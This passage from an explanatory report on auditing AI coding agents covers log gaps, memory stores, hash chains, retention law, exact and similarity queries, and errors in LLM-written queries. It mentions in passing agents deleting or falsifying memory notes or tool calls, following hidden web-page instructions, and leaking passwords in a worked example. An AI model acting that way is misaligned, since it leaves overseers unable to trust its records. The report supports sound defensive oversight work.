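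The evidence that the fault existed is good. According to heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, the security researcher Michael Bargury had shown it at a conference in August 2024, a year before Microsoft fixed it. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described a single test by one customer, the writer, who asked for a summary without a link or reference and found that the audit record listed the files. The account of Microsoft's response rests mainly on Korman, and nobody has published how many entries were affected. Korman found the fault by accident, so some users probably triggered it without meaning to.

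The fix did not help anyone with a question about earlier months. The log normally records Copilot's access to a file as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access, so an investigator could not have used the usual file records instead. A company that searched its log for readers of a confidential document could have received an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing.

### Write the questions first

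An organisation can find many of these gaps before an incident by listing the questions a reviewer would ask and working out what the system must record to answer each one. Yin and colleagues do this for AI agents that carry out scientific research, with questions such as what supports a claim or who accepted it. The same exercise for the coding agent in the example gives a table like this one.

| Question | What the log must contain | Would metadata like Elastic's be enough? |
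|---|---|---|
| Which agents read config/prod.env by name? | File path, session, time | Yes |
| Did deploy.py open the file? | Files opened by every process the agent started | No |
| What did r6 send out? | The data sent, or a hash | Only if the command line shows it |
| Did a person approve the command first? | The approval, with its time | No, the listed fields include no approval |
| Why did the agent do it? | Prompts, the text it read, reasoning | No |
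| Was the collector running that day? | An independent list of active machines | Only together with such a list |

Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The verdict can be that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log is insufficient to decide. They prove that if a rule needs a field that none of the relevant records contain, the verdict is always that the log is insufficient. Without a record of approval, for example, a run with approval and a run without it would leave identical logs. Recording more events without that field would not distinguish them.

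Agent logs often omit approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks whether events happened in the required order. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

The next step is to perform known actions and search the log for them, because a table can't show that the collector works. Elastic recommends a small version of this test, which is to run the agent once from the command line and look at the last line of the log. A fuller test would read a harmless marked file by every route an agent might take, including directly, with a wildcard, through a script, from a copy and under a personal account, and then count how many of those reads a query finds. The unusual routes matter most. Before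 Microsoft's fix, a tester who asked Copilot for an ordinary summary would have found a correct entry and missed the fault. The test also needs repeating after updates, because Elastic found that agent vendors change what their hooks report.

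## How should the logs be kept, protected and shared?

Some products already keep a searchable record of what an agent does, but for the agent's own use. *Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a folder of notes that persists between sessions. Claude checks the folder before it starts a task and records its progress there as it works.

Claude-Mem, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, takes notes on the agent's tool calls. After each call, it uses a language model to extract a title, a short narrative, facts and file references from the raw output and save them in a database on the user's machine. When a new session starts, the add-on gives the agent notes from the project's last ten sessions, and the agent can search for older ones.

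A store kept to help an agent with its next task is weak evidence of what the agent did, even though it can look like an audit log and an investigator can search it in much the same way.

### Why an agent's memory is weak evidence

Summaries leave things out. Suppose a memory product reduced session 3 of the eight-record log to "backed up the production settings and checked the copy". The agent could work well from that note, but an investigator who searched it for config/prod.env would find nothing, and nobody reading it would learn that tmp/a.txt still contains the passwords. The summary could also be wrong, and nobody could check it without the original records.

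Memory products also discard old material. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time. A plugin listed on Anthropic's site compresses each session into daily notes, then combines those into a seven-day "recent" file and an older archive. Discarding old material is sensible for an assistant, but an investigator may need an entry that nobody has opened for months.

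The most serious weakness is that the agent can change its memory store. Claude can create, edit, rename and delete its memory files. An agent that had done something wrong could delete the note about it, and an agent following instructions hidden in a web page could write a false note.

An audit log can include the history of the agent's memory. In Anthropic's design, Claude only requests changes to its notes, and the customer's application carries them out. The application can therefore log every request, including the text of each new note and the old and new wording of each edit. If nothing else changes the files, a reviewer can rebuild any earlier version of a note, even if the note has since been deleted. This helps explain odd behaviour because notes carry information from one session to the next, so a note written on Monday may affect what the agent does on Friday.

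A log store meant for review should be append-only, meaning the system can add records but cannot change or remove them before their retention period ends. It should keep the raw originals and use any summaries only as an index to them. The agent and the account it runs under should have no permission to alter existing records.

The system also has to save each tool call as it happens. During a long task, Anthropic's software can clear old tool calls and results from the agent's context window, which is the model's input text. A transcript copied from that window at the end of the run would lack the cleared calls and results.

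Elastic's collector only partly meets these conditions. The developer can edit a record until it leaves the laptop for the central store, and presumably the coding agent can too, since it runs under the developer's account. Elastic calls the system tamper-evident "at the fleet level", but its check for machines that have stopped sending records would not detect an edited record.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

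A hash chain can reveal that a line of the log was edited. It uses a hash function, H, which computes a text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The logging system computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

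hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, ‖ means joining the two texts end to end, and h0 is an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

Suppose someone tries to hide that r4 printed the passwords by changing its command from "cat config/*.env" to "cat docs/*.md". A checker who recomputes H(h3 ‖ r4) from the altered record gets a value that differs from the stored h4, so the check fails at r4. The forger can replace h4 with the new value, but then the check fails at r5, because the system computed h5 from the old h4. To make the chain consistent, the forger has to recompute every hash from h4 to h8.

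That takes a fraction of a second, since the hash function is public and the calculation involves no secret. The chain alone therefore doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole store. Regularly copying the latest hash to a place the forger can't reach, such as an outside auditor's server, makes such a forgery detectable. If the auditor holds the original h8, the forged chain will end in a different value. An auditor who received h8 at 6 p.m. also knows that all eight records existed in their present form by then.

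| What happened | Check of the chain alone | Check against the auditor's copy of h8 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited r4 and left the hashes alone | Fails at r4 | Fails |
| Someone edited r4 and recomputed h4 to h8 | Passes | Fails |
| Someone deleted r7 and r8, with their hashes | Passes | Fails |
| The system never recorded that deploy.py opened the file | Passes | Passes |
| r8 was false when the system first wrote it | Passes | Passes |

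The more often the system sends a hash to the auditor, the fewer records a forger can rewrite without being caught. If the auditor's latest copy were h3, a forger could rewrite everything from r4 onwards undetected. More frequent copies also help to locate a change. If h3 still matches but h6 doesn't, the first altered record is r4, r5 or r6.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded, or show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If an agent falsified a tool call before it reached the log, as some agents may have done at OpenAI, the hash chain would preserve the false entry. Only a separate record, such as one kept by a gateway, could expose the falsification.

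Hash chains also make it harder to delete records lawfully, because a checker needs the text of each record to recompute its hash. One solution is to chain fingerprints of the records instead of the records themselves:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(rᵢ))

The organisation can then delete a record's text, keep its fingerprint and still check the rest of the chain. But the fingerprint of a short text, such as a password, can reveal that text, because anyone can hash a list of likely passwords and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and to delete that value along with the text.

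### How long to keep them

The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to keep logs for a long time. In August, Anthropic found a break-in from January. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from January would have been gone by the end of July. A 30-day limit would also have erased the transcripts of the earliest of the three incidents it found in July.

Short records are cheap to store, so cost is a weak objection to keeping them. Elastic collected about 13 million events in two months. If each took up two kilobytes, the total would be 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Cost is a stronger objection to keeping full transcripts, because a transcript that includes the text of every file the agent read can be thousands of times larger than a short record. An organisation could keep the short records for years and the full contents for months. After the contents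 were deleted, it could often still tell which files an agent had opened, but rarely why.

Logs can contain personal data about users, employees and people mentioned in the files an agent reads. EU data protection law allows an organisation to keep such data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires, and the possibility of needing it later is a poor purpose on its own.

Some customers don't want their supplier to keep any data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the supplier normally stores nothing. Anthropic's memory feature is eligible for this arrangement, in which case Anthropic keeps none of the data sent through the feature after returning the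 response. The notes stay in the customer's own storage. A customer with this kind of contract may therefore hold the only record of what its agent did, and if it keeps no log either, an investigator will have very little evidence.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero retention, but suggest that strict conditions for it could at least make misuse less common. Otherwise, they recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would also allow longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases or views weapons-related content.

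Extending the retention period only works if somebody suspects a problem before it runs out, and at Anthropic nobody did for months. The better safeguard is to keep logs of risky work for longer from the start, including logs of tests in which agents practise breaking into computers. Once somebody suspects a problem, the organisation should suspend automatic deletion everywhere, including on individual machines. Elastic's script, for instance, deletes local log files after 30 days.

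### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would not normally fall into either group.

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after its release. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the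 result. The article lists no fields for other systems, so it doesn't specify whether an agent's log must include the arguments and results of its tool calls.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under both articles, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

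None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The text of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
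| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The amendments keep the six-month minimum, but they allow the European Commission to limit some requirements, including the duties in Articles 12 and 19, for products under Annex I where other product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers.

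Rules for ordinary computer logs set similar or longer periods. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires twelve months of audit logs, with the latest three immediately available. Only the twelve-month minimum would have been long enough to preserve Anthropic's January transcript until August.

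### Who should be able to read them

Elastic's logs record in detail how individual engineers work. The company compares them to records of which internet addresses its staff look up, which are useful in aggregate but sensitive for any one person. It hid the agent-log fields from its general security staff and gave full access only to the small team that runs the system. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search it and why. Elastic says nobody objected. Staff may be reluctant to object to their employer's security measures, but telling them in advance is still much better than letting them find out for themselves. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

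This arrangement has some weak points. Because each record keeps Cursor's raw description, an update to Cursor could add file contents or prompts to the log before anyone at Elastic had decided to collect them. Commands can also include passwords, so a store of commands from across a company would attract attackers. Anyone who copies Elastic's published settings should also check whether the "message" field still contains the whole record. The access rule hides fields whose names begin with "ai_hooks", but the software extracts those fields from "message".

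Restricting access also makes investigations harder, because a security analyst without the special permission can't search the agent records and has to know that they exist and ask for help. Letting users remove material before storage is riskier still. Claude-Mem drops any text marked as private, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, but in an audit log this would let the person under investigation decide what the investigator could see.

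Outside investigations raise the same conflict on a larger scale. Ezell and colleagues argue that if incident data stay inside the company, outsiders can't analyse the causes or hold the developer to account. Developers may not use the best methods of analysis, and they have little incentive to publish some of what they find. METR's work at OpenAI supports this argument, since its checks showed how incomplete the company's first selection of transcripts was.

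The developer also has legitimate concerns about sharing logs. A complete log may contain customers' prompts, working passwords and details of proprietary software, and most of the people whose data it contains had nothing to do with the incident. Every additional copy can leak. Ezell and colleagues would therefore include only redacted logs in incident reports. For the most sensitive material, such as the model itself, they suggest secure arrangements, including access on the developer's premises, but only for incidents serious enough to justify them. METR read OpenAI's unredacted transcripts on site, so investigators can get fuller access without receiving a copy.

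In some cases a developer may be legally required to keep or share its logs. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of companies under its direct supervision, copy their records and order them to retain data. A retention order can't recover data the company has already deleted.

Careful redaction can reduce the conflict. If the developer blacks out every password in the example log, an investigator can't tell whether the data sent out in r6 included the passwords that r4 had printed. If the redaction software instead replaces each password with its own label, such as "secret 17", everywhere it appears, the investigator can follow the password from one record to the next without seeing it. This works only if the software recognises the password each time. If the agent compressed or encoded the file before sending it, the software wouldn't recognise the passwords inside,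 and the investigator would need the original data.

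## How can an investigator find every action that touched a sensitive file?

An investigator who knows the name of a leaked file can start with an exact query, which sets conditions on the fields or text of a record and returns every record that meets them. If a query for records whose file field is config/prod.env returns nothing, no record in the search scope has that value in that field. A ranked list of the ten best matches can't establish this. But an agent may still have read the file, because a log can record the same action in many ways.

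### A query in words

The query below is in ES|QL, the language of the data store where Elastic keeps its agent records. Each line passes its result to the next.

```
FROM agent_log
| WHERE file_path == "config/prod.env"
| STATS actions = COUNT(*) BY session
| SORT actions DESC
| LIMIT 100
```

The query selects the agent log records whose file path is exactly config/prod.env, counts them for each session, and lists the sessions from highest count to lowest, up to 100 rows.

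On the eight-record log, this returns one row each for sessions 1 and 3, both with a count of one. It misses session 2, where the agent printed the whole file with a shell command, because the record holds that command in a different field.

A condition can also be a text pattern. In ES|QL, LIKE "*.env" matches every path that ends in ".env", because the asterisk stands for any run of characters. RLIKE takes a regular expression, a more precise notation for patterns. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) also describes queries that join records, for example to find users who logged in from two addresses within 60 seconds. A plain text search can't do this, since no single line contains the answer.

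Conditions that exclude records can also remove ones the investigator needs. Elastic's sample record of a shell command has an empty file-path field. In ES|QL, as in most query languages, comparing an empty field with a value gives neither true nor false, and the query drops the record. An investigator who filters out irrelevant records with the condition "file path is not README.md" will therefore also lose every shell command.

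### Finding all five records

Five actions in the example touched the contents of config/prod.env: those in records r1, r3, r4, r7 and r8. Suppose the log has one field for the file an action names and another for shell commands, and that r7, the record of the copy, has the original's path in its file field. The investigator then needs four searches to find all five.

| Search | Adds | Recall so far |
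|---|---|---|
| File field is exactly config/prod.env | r1, r7 | 2/5 |
| ".env" appears in any field | r4 | 3/5 |
| Operating-system records show that a program opened config/prod.env | r3 | 4/5 |
| File field is tmp/a.txt, the copy made in r7 | r8 | 5/5 |

The second search has to use a looser term than the file name. Searching every field for "prod.env" would miss r4, because its command was "cat config/*.env". Searching for ".env" finds it, but in a real project this would also return every action on the settings files for testing and development. The investigator would also have to check whether config/prod.env existed when the command in r4 ran.

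Many ordinary commands that read the file contain neither its path nor ".env". For example, an agent looking for a setting may search the whole config folder for "PASSWORD" and get back the matching lines from every file in it. If the agent is already working inside that folder, it will call the file "prod.env", which a search for the full path would miss. On most Macs and Windows machines, "Config/Prod.env" also opens the file, but a case-sensitive search would miss it. People and programs often use command lines in these ways, so such commands don't suggest that an agent was hiding anything.

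The third search finds r3 because the operating system recorded that deploy.py opened config/prod.env. It also recorded which process started deploy.py, so the investigator can trace the file access back to the agent's command.

These records also solve the wildcard problem. The command line replaces the asterisk with real file names before "cat" runs, so the operating system records config/prod.env by name. A single condition on the path in these records would have found r1, r3, r4 and r7.

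The difficulty is linking system events to the right session. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of record for 4,047 sessions, with about 3,500 system events per session. They ran every session in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate monitor. When they checked 30 sessions that had run three at a time, they found none of the 8,240 events in the wrong session's log. But their method doesn't cover agents built into a code editor, like the one Elastic's developers use. With those agents, an investigator would be less sure whether the agent or the developer had opened a file.

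### Following the copy

No query on the name config/prod.env can find r8, because r8 records a read of the copy, tmp/a.txt. The investigator gets the copy's name from r7 and searches for actions on it after r7. If one of those actions made another copy, the investigator searches for that one too, and continues until no new names appear. This is slow by hand, and a "copied from" field in the log would make it easier. Such a field would follow the advice of Yin and colleagues to record relations such as derivation as facts that a reviewer can query separately.

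Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a system that follows files automatically on Linux machines. It puts a mark on the agent's process and passes the mark along by fixed rules:

- A program that a marked program starts gets the mark.
- A file that a marked program writes to gets the mark.
- A program that reads a marked file gets the mark.
- When a marked program ends, the program that started it gets the mark.

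Renaming a file doesn't remove the mark, because the system attaches it to the file itself rather than the name. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of programs and files that was missing from the agent software's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

Cui and colleagues mark the agent first, to find everything it influenced. An investigator could instead mark a sensitive file first and apply the same rules. In session 3, the rules would then mark the program that read config/prod.env, the copy that program wrote, and whatever read the copy in r8.

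The rules deliberately mark too much. In session 2, the mark would pass from the file to "cat", and from "cat" back to the agent when "cat" finished. Every program the agent started after that would have the mark, including any that sent the data in r6. This would give the investigator a good reason to look at r6, but it wouldn't show that the data included the passwords.

### What an exact query is complete for

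An exact query finds every record that matches its conditions, but it can miss other relevant records. The first search in the example found every record with config/prod.env in its file field. The investigator wanted to know about the file's contents, though, and had to write three more searches to answer that question.

Searches of ordinary computer logs have the same problem. Luo and colleagues wrote a one-line text search for lines containing the address of a certain kind of network server. It found about 42,000 of the 152,000 relevant lines, a recall of 0.28. The search covered the two message types that contain such addresses most often, but other types also contained them. Someone looking at 42,000 correct results would have little reason to suspect that most of the relevant lines were missing.

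An investigator should report the search condition along with the result, as in "No record from March to June has this path in its file or command field." Someone else can check that statement against the logs, but the conclusion that no agent read the file also depends on what the logging captured.

### Patterns that match too much

Passwords are credentials, so an investigator might search the example log for "*credentials*". The only result is r5, in which the agent read a planning document called docs/credentials-plan.md, so precision and recall are both zero.

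Elastic got the same kind of false hit when it searched its logs for agents that had opened credential files. Its pattern also matched project and plan names that included the word. Elastic fixed this by anchoring the pattern to the file name, so that it matches only "credentials" or "credentials" followed by an extension such as ".json". On the example log, the anchored pattern correctly leaves out r5 and returns nothing. It still misses config/prod.env, because narrowing a condition can't add missing records.

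Elastic's published query could miss records that matter in an investigation. It checks only the file path, so it would miss the command in r4. Its pattern for settings files requires the path to end in ".env", which excludes ".env.local", a common name for a developer's own settings file. Its pattern for credential files requires a slash before the name, so it wouldn't match a path recorded as just "credentials.json". The query is reasonable for a dashboard that staff check every day, but someone tracing a leak should add the command field and loosen the patterns, then discard the false matches by hand.

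A good first step is to group the log's records by file path and list each distinct path with its count. This shows whether the log uses full or relative paths and whether it contains variants such as ".env.local". Grouping can also reveal things that nobody knew to look for. When Elastic grouped its records by MCP server, a type of outside service that gives agents extra tools, it found more than 300 servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each. Its previous list had included only the servers people remembered to mention.

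### When a read is normal

Agents routinely read .env files because software projects keep their connection settings there. Elastic's credential query therefore returns many harmless results, which the company recommends using to establish a baseline of normal activity for each machine. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour, in folders outside the agent's current project, deserve a closer look.

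An investigator can build a baseline by counting the reads per machine per day over several ordinary weeks, then compare the suspect period with it. Each count should cover the same types of event. Elastic's query labels its count "reads" but doesn't filter by event type, so the count probably also includes edits to the same files.

A baseline helps most when nobody knows yet whether anything has happened. It is much less useful for tracing a known leak, because one read is enough to expose a password. In the example, the agent printed the settings only once, in session 2, so the number of reads would not have looked unusual. An investigator tracing the leaked passwords should look at every read of the file, even if the total is normal.

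### When the list stops at 1,000

According to Elastic's *ES|QL limitations*, a query returns up to 1,000 rows by default, and a user can request up to 10,000, or more if an administrator raises the maximum. A result of exactly 1,000 rows is therefore probably incomplete.

A company can reach these limits quickly. If each of the 1,100 machines in Elastic's records logged four reads of credential files a day, there would be 4,400 records a day. The default limit would cover less than a quarter of one day, and the maximum would cover a little over two days.

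The limit applies to the rows a query returns, not the records it searches, so a count is still correct. An investigator can run the count first and compare it with the number of rows in the list. If the list is shorter, investigators usually split the search by day or by machine until every part fits within the limit. A list that shows the newest records first and stops at 1,000 will leave out the oldest ones, which may include the start of an incident.

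### Queries written by a language model

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LogCopilot* that engineers writing these queries have to know both the query language and the details of the log, such as where in a message a particular value appears. Many products now let the investigator ask a question in plain language and have a language model turn it into a query or short program. That query or program then runs over every record in the same way each time, so the model doesn't need to read the log itself.

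A program written by a model can search logs more accurately than a script a person writes in a hurry. Luo and colleagues gave a model examples of each type of message in a log and had it write a program to answer a question. On 133 questions about five kinds of security log, the programs had an average F measure of 0.939, with 0.973 for simple questions and 0.905 for complex ones. The researchers also wrote their own scripts, as an analyst with only a few minutes might, and these averaged about 0.66 on the complex questions. In one case, the model found all 152,000 relevant lines, while the researchers' text search had found 42,000.

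But its failures were hard to spot. One question asked for invalid sequences of network messages. The model's program found only 19% of them, but 99.8% of the results it returned were correct, so someone reading those results would have thought the search was almost perfect. When Luo and colleagues repeated the benchmark with GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.838, every program that scored zero had run without an error and returned the wrong rows. A few questions went from complete failure to a perfect score between runs, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

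Other studies also find that a valid query can still be wrong. In *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested systems that write queries in KQL, a Microsoft query language, on 230 security questions. About 91% of the best system's queries were valid for the database, but the columns in their filters had an average overlap of only 0.54 with those in the reference queries. That score also penalises harmless extra conditions, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the queries were wrong. They warn that a filter on the wrong column "silently returns no rows". An investigator who asks whether any agent opened a file, and sees only "none", will probably believe that no agent did, even if the query checked the wrong column.

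Wrong filters are also a common problem in queries on business databases. *EntSQL* (2026) attributes 54.6% of failed answers mainly to them, including missing conditions and conditions on the wrong column. Public leaderboard scores are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because the benchmarks behind them contain many errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples they checked in one standard benchmark and 62.8% in another.

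### Choices the model doesn't mention

Sometimes a query counts something other than what the investigator meant to count. "How many times did agents touch config/prod.env?" could refer to records, tool calls or sessions. In the example, the answer is five if we count records but three if we count sessions. In Elastic's logs, a single shell command can produce several records, so the number of records could be two or three times the number of commands.

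Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 204 questions that each had two reasonable readings. The models usually answered correctly when the question specified one reading. When the question left the reading open, they gave both answers in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute both, even though the instructions asked for alternatives. The two readings can produce very different answers. For a question about how many bank accounts had made a certain kind of transaction, counting transactions gave 2,260 and counting accounts gave 55.

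Xu and colleagues had the model list the possible readings of a question and then answer each one separately. This raised the share of open questions that received every answer by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer. An investigator can do the same by asking what the question might mean before asking for the number.

A written explanation from the model helps, but it can't replace the query. In tests by Xu and colleagues, when a model's output included the interpretation it had used, that interpretation matched the query at least 99% of the time. But the output often didn't mention that there was more than one possible interpretation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) also describes a failure in which trial accounts are excluded according to the explanation but included in the query.

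Some tools for agent logs show the user the query they run. Transluce, an AI research organisation, makes Docent, software for analysing collections of agent runs. A coding agent turns the user's question into a read-only query, which appears as a step in an analysis plan where the user can inspect it. Docent returns at most 10,000 rows. It also searches only one collection at a time, so a user who asks about "all our agents" needs to check which collection the query covered.

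Suppose an investigator asks a model whether any agent read config/prod.env, and the model writes a query for records where the tool is "read file" and the path is exactly config/prod.env. The query returns only r1, so the model reports that one agent read the file, in session 1. Given only this answer, the investigator might change the passwords and close the case. If the model also shows the query, the investigator can see that it left out shell commands, scripts and copies, and can search for those next.

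## How does search by similarity find related past operations?

An investigator who finds a suspicious operation usually wants to know whether an agent has done something like it before. In session 2 of the eight-record log, the agent printed the settings files and soon afterwards sent data to an outside address. An earlier case might have involved a different file, command or tool, so the investigator can't write an exact condition to find it. Similarity search instead uses the known operation as an example. It scores the records in the search scope by how closely they resemble it and lists the highest scores first. The results depend heavily on whether the search compares words, meanings or sequences of actions.

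### Ranking by words

Many search engines rank texts by the words they share with the query, using a formula from the 1990s called BM25. For each record, BM25 adds up a score for every query word that the record contains. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, a 2025 paper on a question-answering system for students, sets out the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

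IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) + 1)

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is. N is the number of records in the log, and n is the number that contain the word. In a log of a million records, a word found in five of them has an IDF of 12.1, while a word found in 100,000 has an IDF of 2.3. A match on an unusual file name therefore counts about five times as much as a match on a common word such as "config".

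Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the record. Each repetition raises the score by less than the one before. With the typical setting of k₁ = 1.5 and a record of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. The multiplier never reaches 2.5. Without this limit, output from a script that printed the same path a thousand times would dominate the results.

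L is the length of the record and A is the average length. The constant b, typically 0.75, sets how much a record's score falls for being long. In a record four times the average length, a word that occurs once adds only 0.43 times its IDF to the score. This makes sense for articles, because a long text contains many words by chance, but it is less suitable for agent logs. If the log keeps the results of tool calls, r4 gets a lower score just because its command printed several settings files in full.

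BM25 can find partial matches that an exact query would miss. If the software splits paths at every slash and full stop, "config/prod.env" and "config/*.env" share the words "config" and "env". But BM25 ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "cp config/prod.env tmp/a.txt", which copies the settings to a temporary file, and "cp tmp/a.txt config/prod.env", which overwrites the settings with that file.

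An investigator can also combine ranking with exact conditions. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes conditions with AND, OR and NOT, and BM25 ranks the texts that meet them. For example, an investigator could require a shell command from before July and rank the matching records. Every record that meets the conditions is on the list, so the ranking only determines which ones the investigator reads first.

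### Ranking by meaning

An investigator who searches for "sent the passwords" with BM25 may miss an earlier case in which the agent "uploaded the keys", because the two phrases share only the word "the". Semantic search can connect them. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers). Developers train the model on pairs of related texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

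Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cosine similarity = (q · r) ÷ (length of q × length of r)

Here q is the query's vector, r is the record's vector, and q · r means multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. Real vectors are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses vectors of two numbers. If q is (0.8, 0.6) and r is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A record at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0 because its vector is at a right angle to the query's.

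In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of pandas, a Python data analysis library, for the file that a particular change had edited. The query's wording affected how both methods ranked that file. When the query described the faulty behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. When the query was the developer's original title, which began with "DOC" and mentioned "docs", BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while the embedding model ranked it first.

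An investigator will often get better results by using the suspicious record itself as the query, rather than a question about it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The user needs the crash log from two sessions earlier, but the most similar text in the store may be another sentence about crashing. Before searching with a record, the investigator needs to remove the time, session number and user name. Otherwise BM25 will favour records from the same session or user, because those identifiers are rare words.

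### Searching millions of vectors

The simplest way to find the nearest vectors is to compare the query with all of them. The agent memory system in *MemFit* (2026) scales all vectors to length 1 and stacks them in a table, so one matrix multiplication gives the cosine similarity between the query and every stored item.

Larger systems usually use an approximate nearest-neighbour index to avoid comparing the query with every vector. The most popular type, according to *When More Cores Hurts* (2026), is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its neighbours. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes these links as arranged in layers, with long links in the upper layers that cross the collection quickly and short ones in the bottom layer. The search starts at the top layer and keeps moving to the linked vector closest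 to the query until none is closer, then drops down a layer and repeats. In the bottom layer, it keeps a queue of candidates. A longer queue makes the search slower but less likely to miss a near neighbour.

Engineers measure such an index by the share of the true nearest neighbours it returns. They call this share recall as well, but it compares the index with an exhaustive search and doesn't measure whether the neighbours are relevant to the question.

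An index can perform well on average and still return poor results for individual queries, as Loh and Lee (2026) show in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*. They tuned three types of index to return 99% of the hundred nearest vectors on average, but between 5% and 19% of queries still missed at least two of the hundred. The share rose to between 51% and 99.6% when the queries differed in kind from the stored data, such as text queries over images, and the index had been tuned without examples of such queries. An investigator who types an English question into an index of shell commands may have the same problem.

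Investigators can often avoid approximate indexes by comparing the query with every vector. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) found that this plain scan is faster than HNSW until a collection holds a few thousand vectors, which would cover the records of many single incidents. Even for the 13 million events in Elastic's store, scanning vectors of a thousand numbers each takes about 13 billion multiplications, which one server can do in seconds if the vectors fit in its memory. That is fast enough for an investigator with twenty queries, though not for a website that answers thousands of visitors at once. Approximate indexes make more sense for a collection the size of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, especially if each transcript is split into many pieces.

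Even an exact scan only ranks every stored operation, so someone has to decide where to stop reading. Most tools stop after a fixed number of results, k. An investigator can instead set a minimum similarity, perhaps based on the similarity score of two operations already known to be alike. A single pair is only a rough guide, and the right minimum varies between embedding models.

### One call, a few steps or a whole session

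The organisation has to decide how much text goes into each searchable item before anyone can search by similarity. This choice affects both keyword and semantic search.

| Unit | What it makes findable | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | A single command or file read like the known one | A pattern across several calls, such as r4 followed by r6 |
| A window of several calls | Short sequences | Steps that are far apart, or on either side of a boundary |
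| A whole session | Sessions with a similar task | One unusual call among hundreds |
| A written summary | The purpose of a session, in plain words | Anything the summary leaves out |

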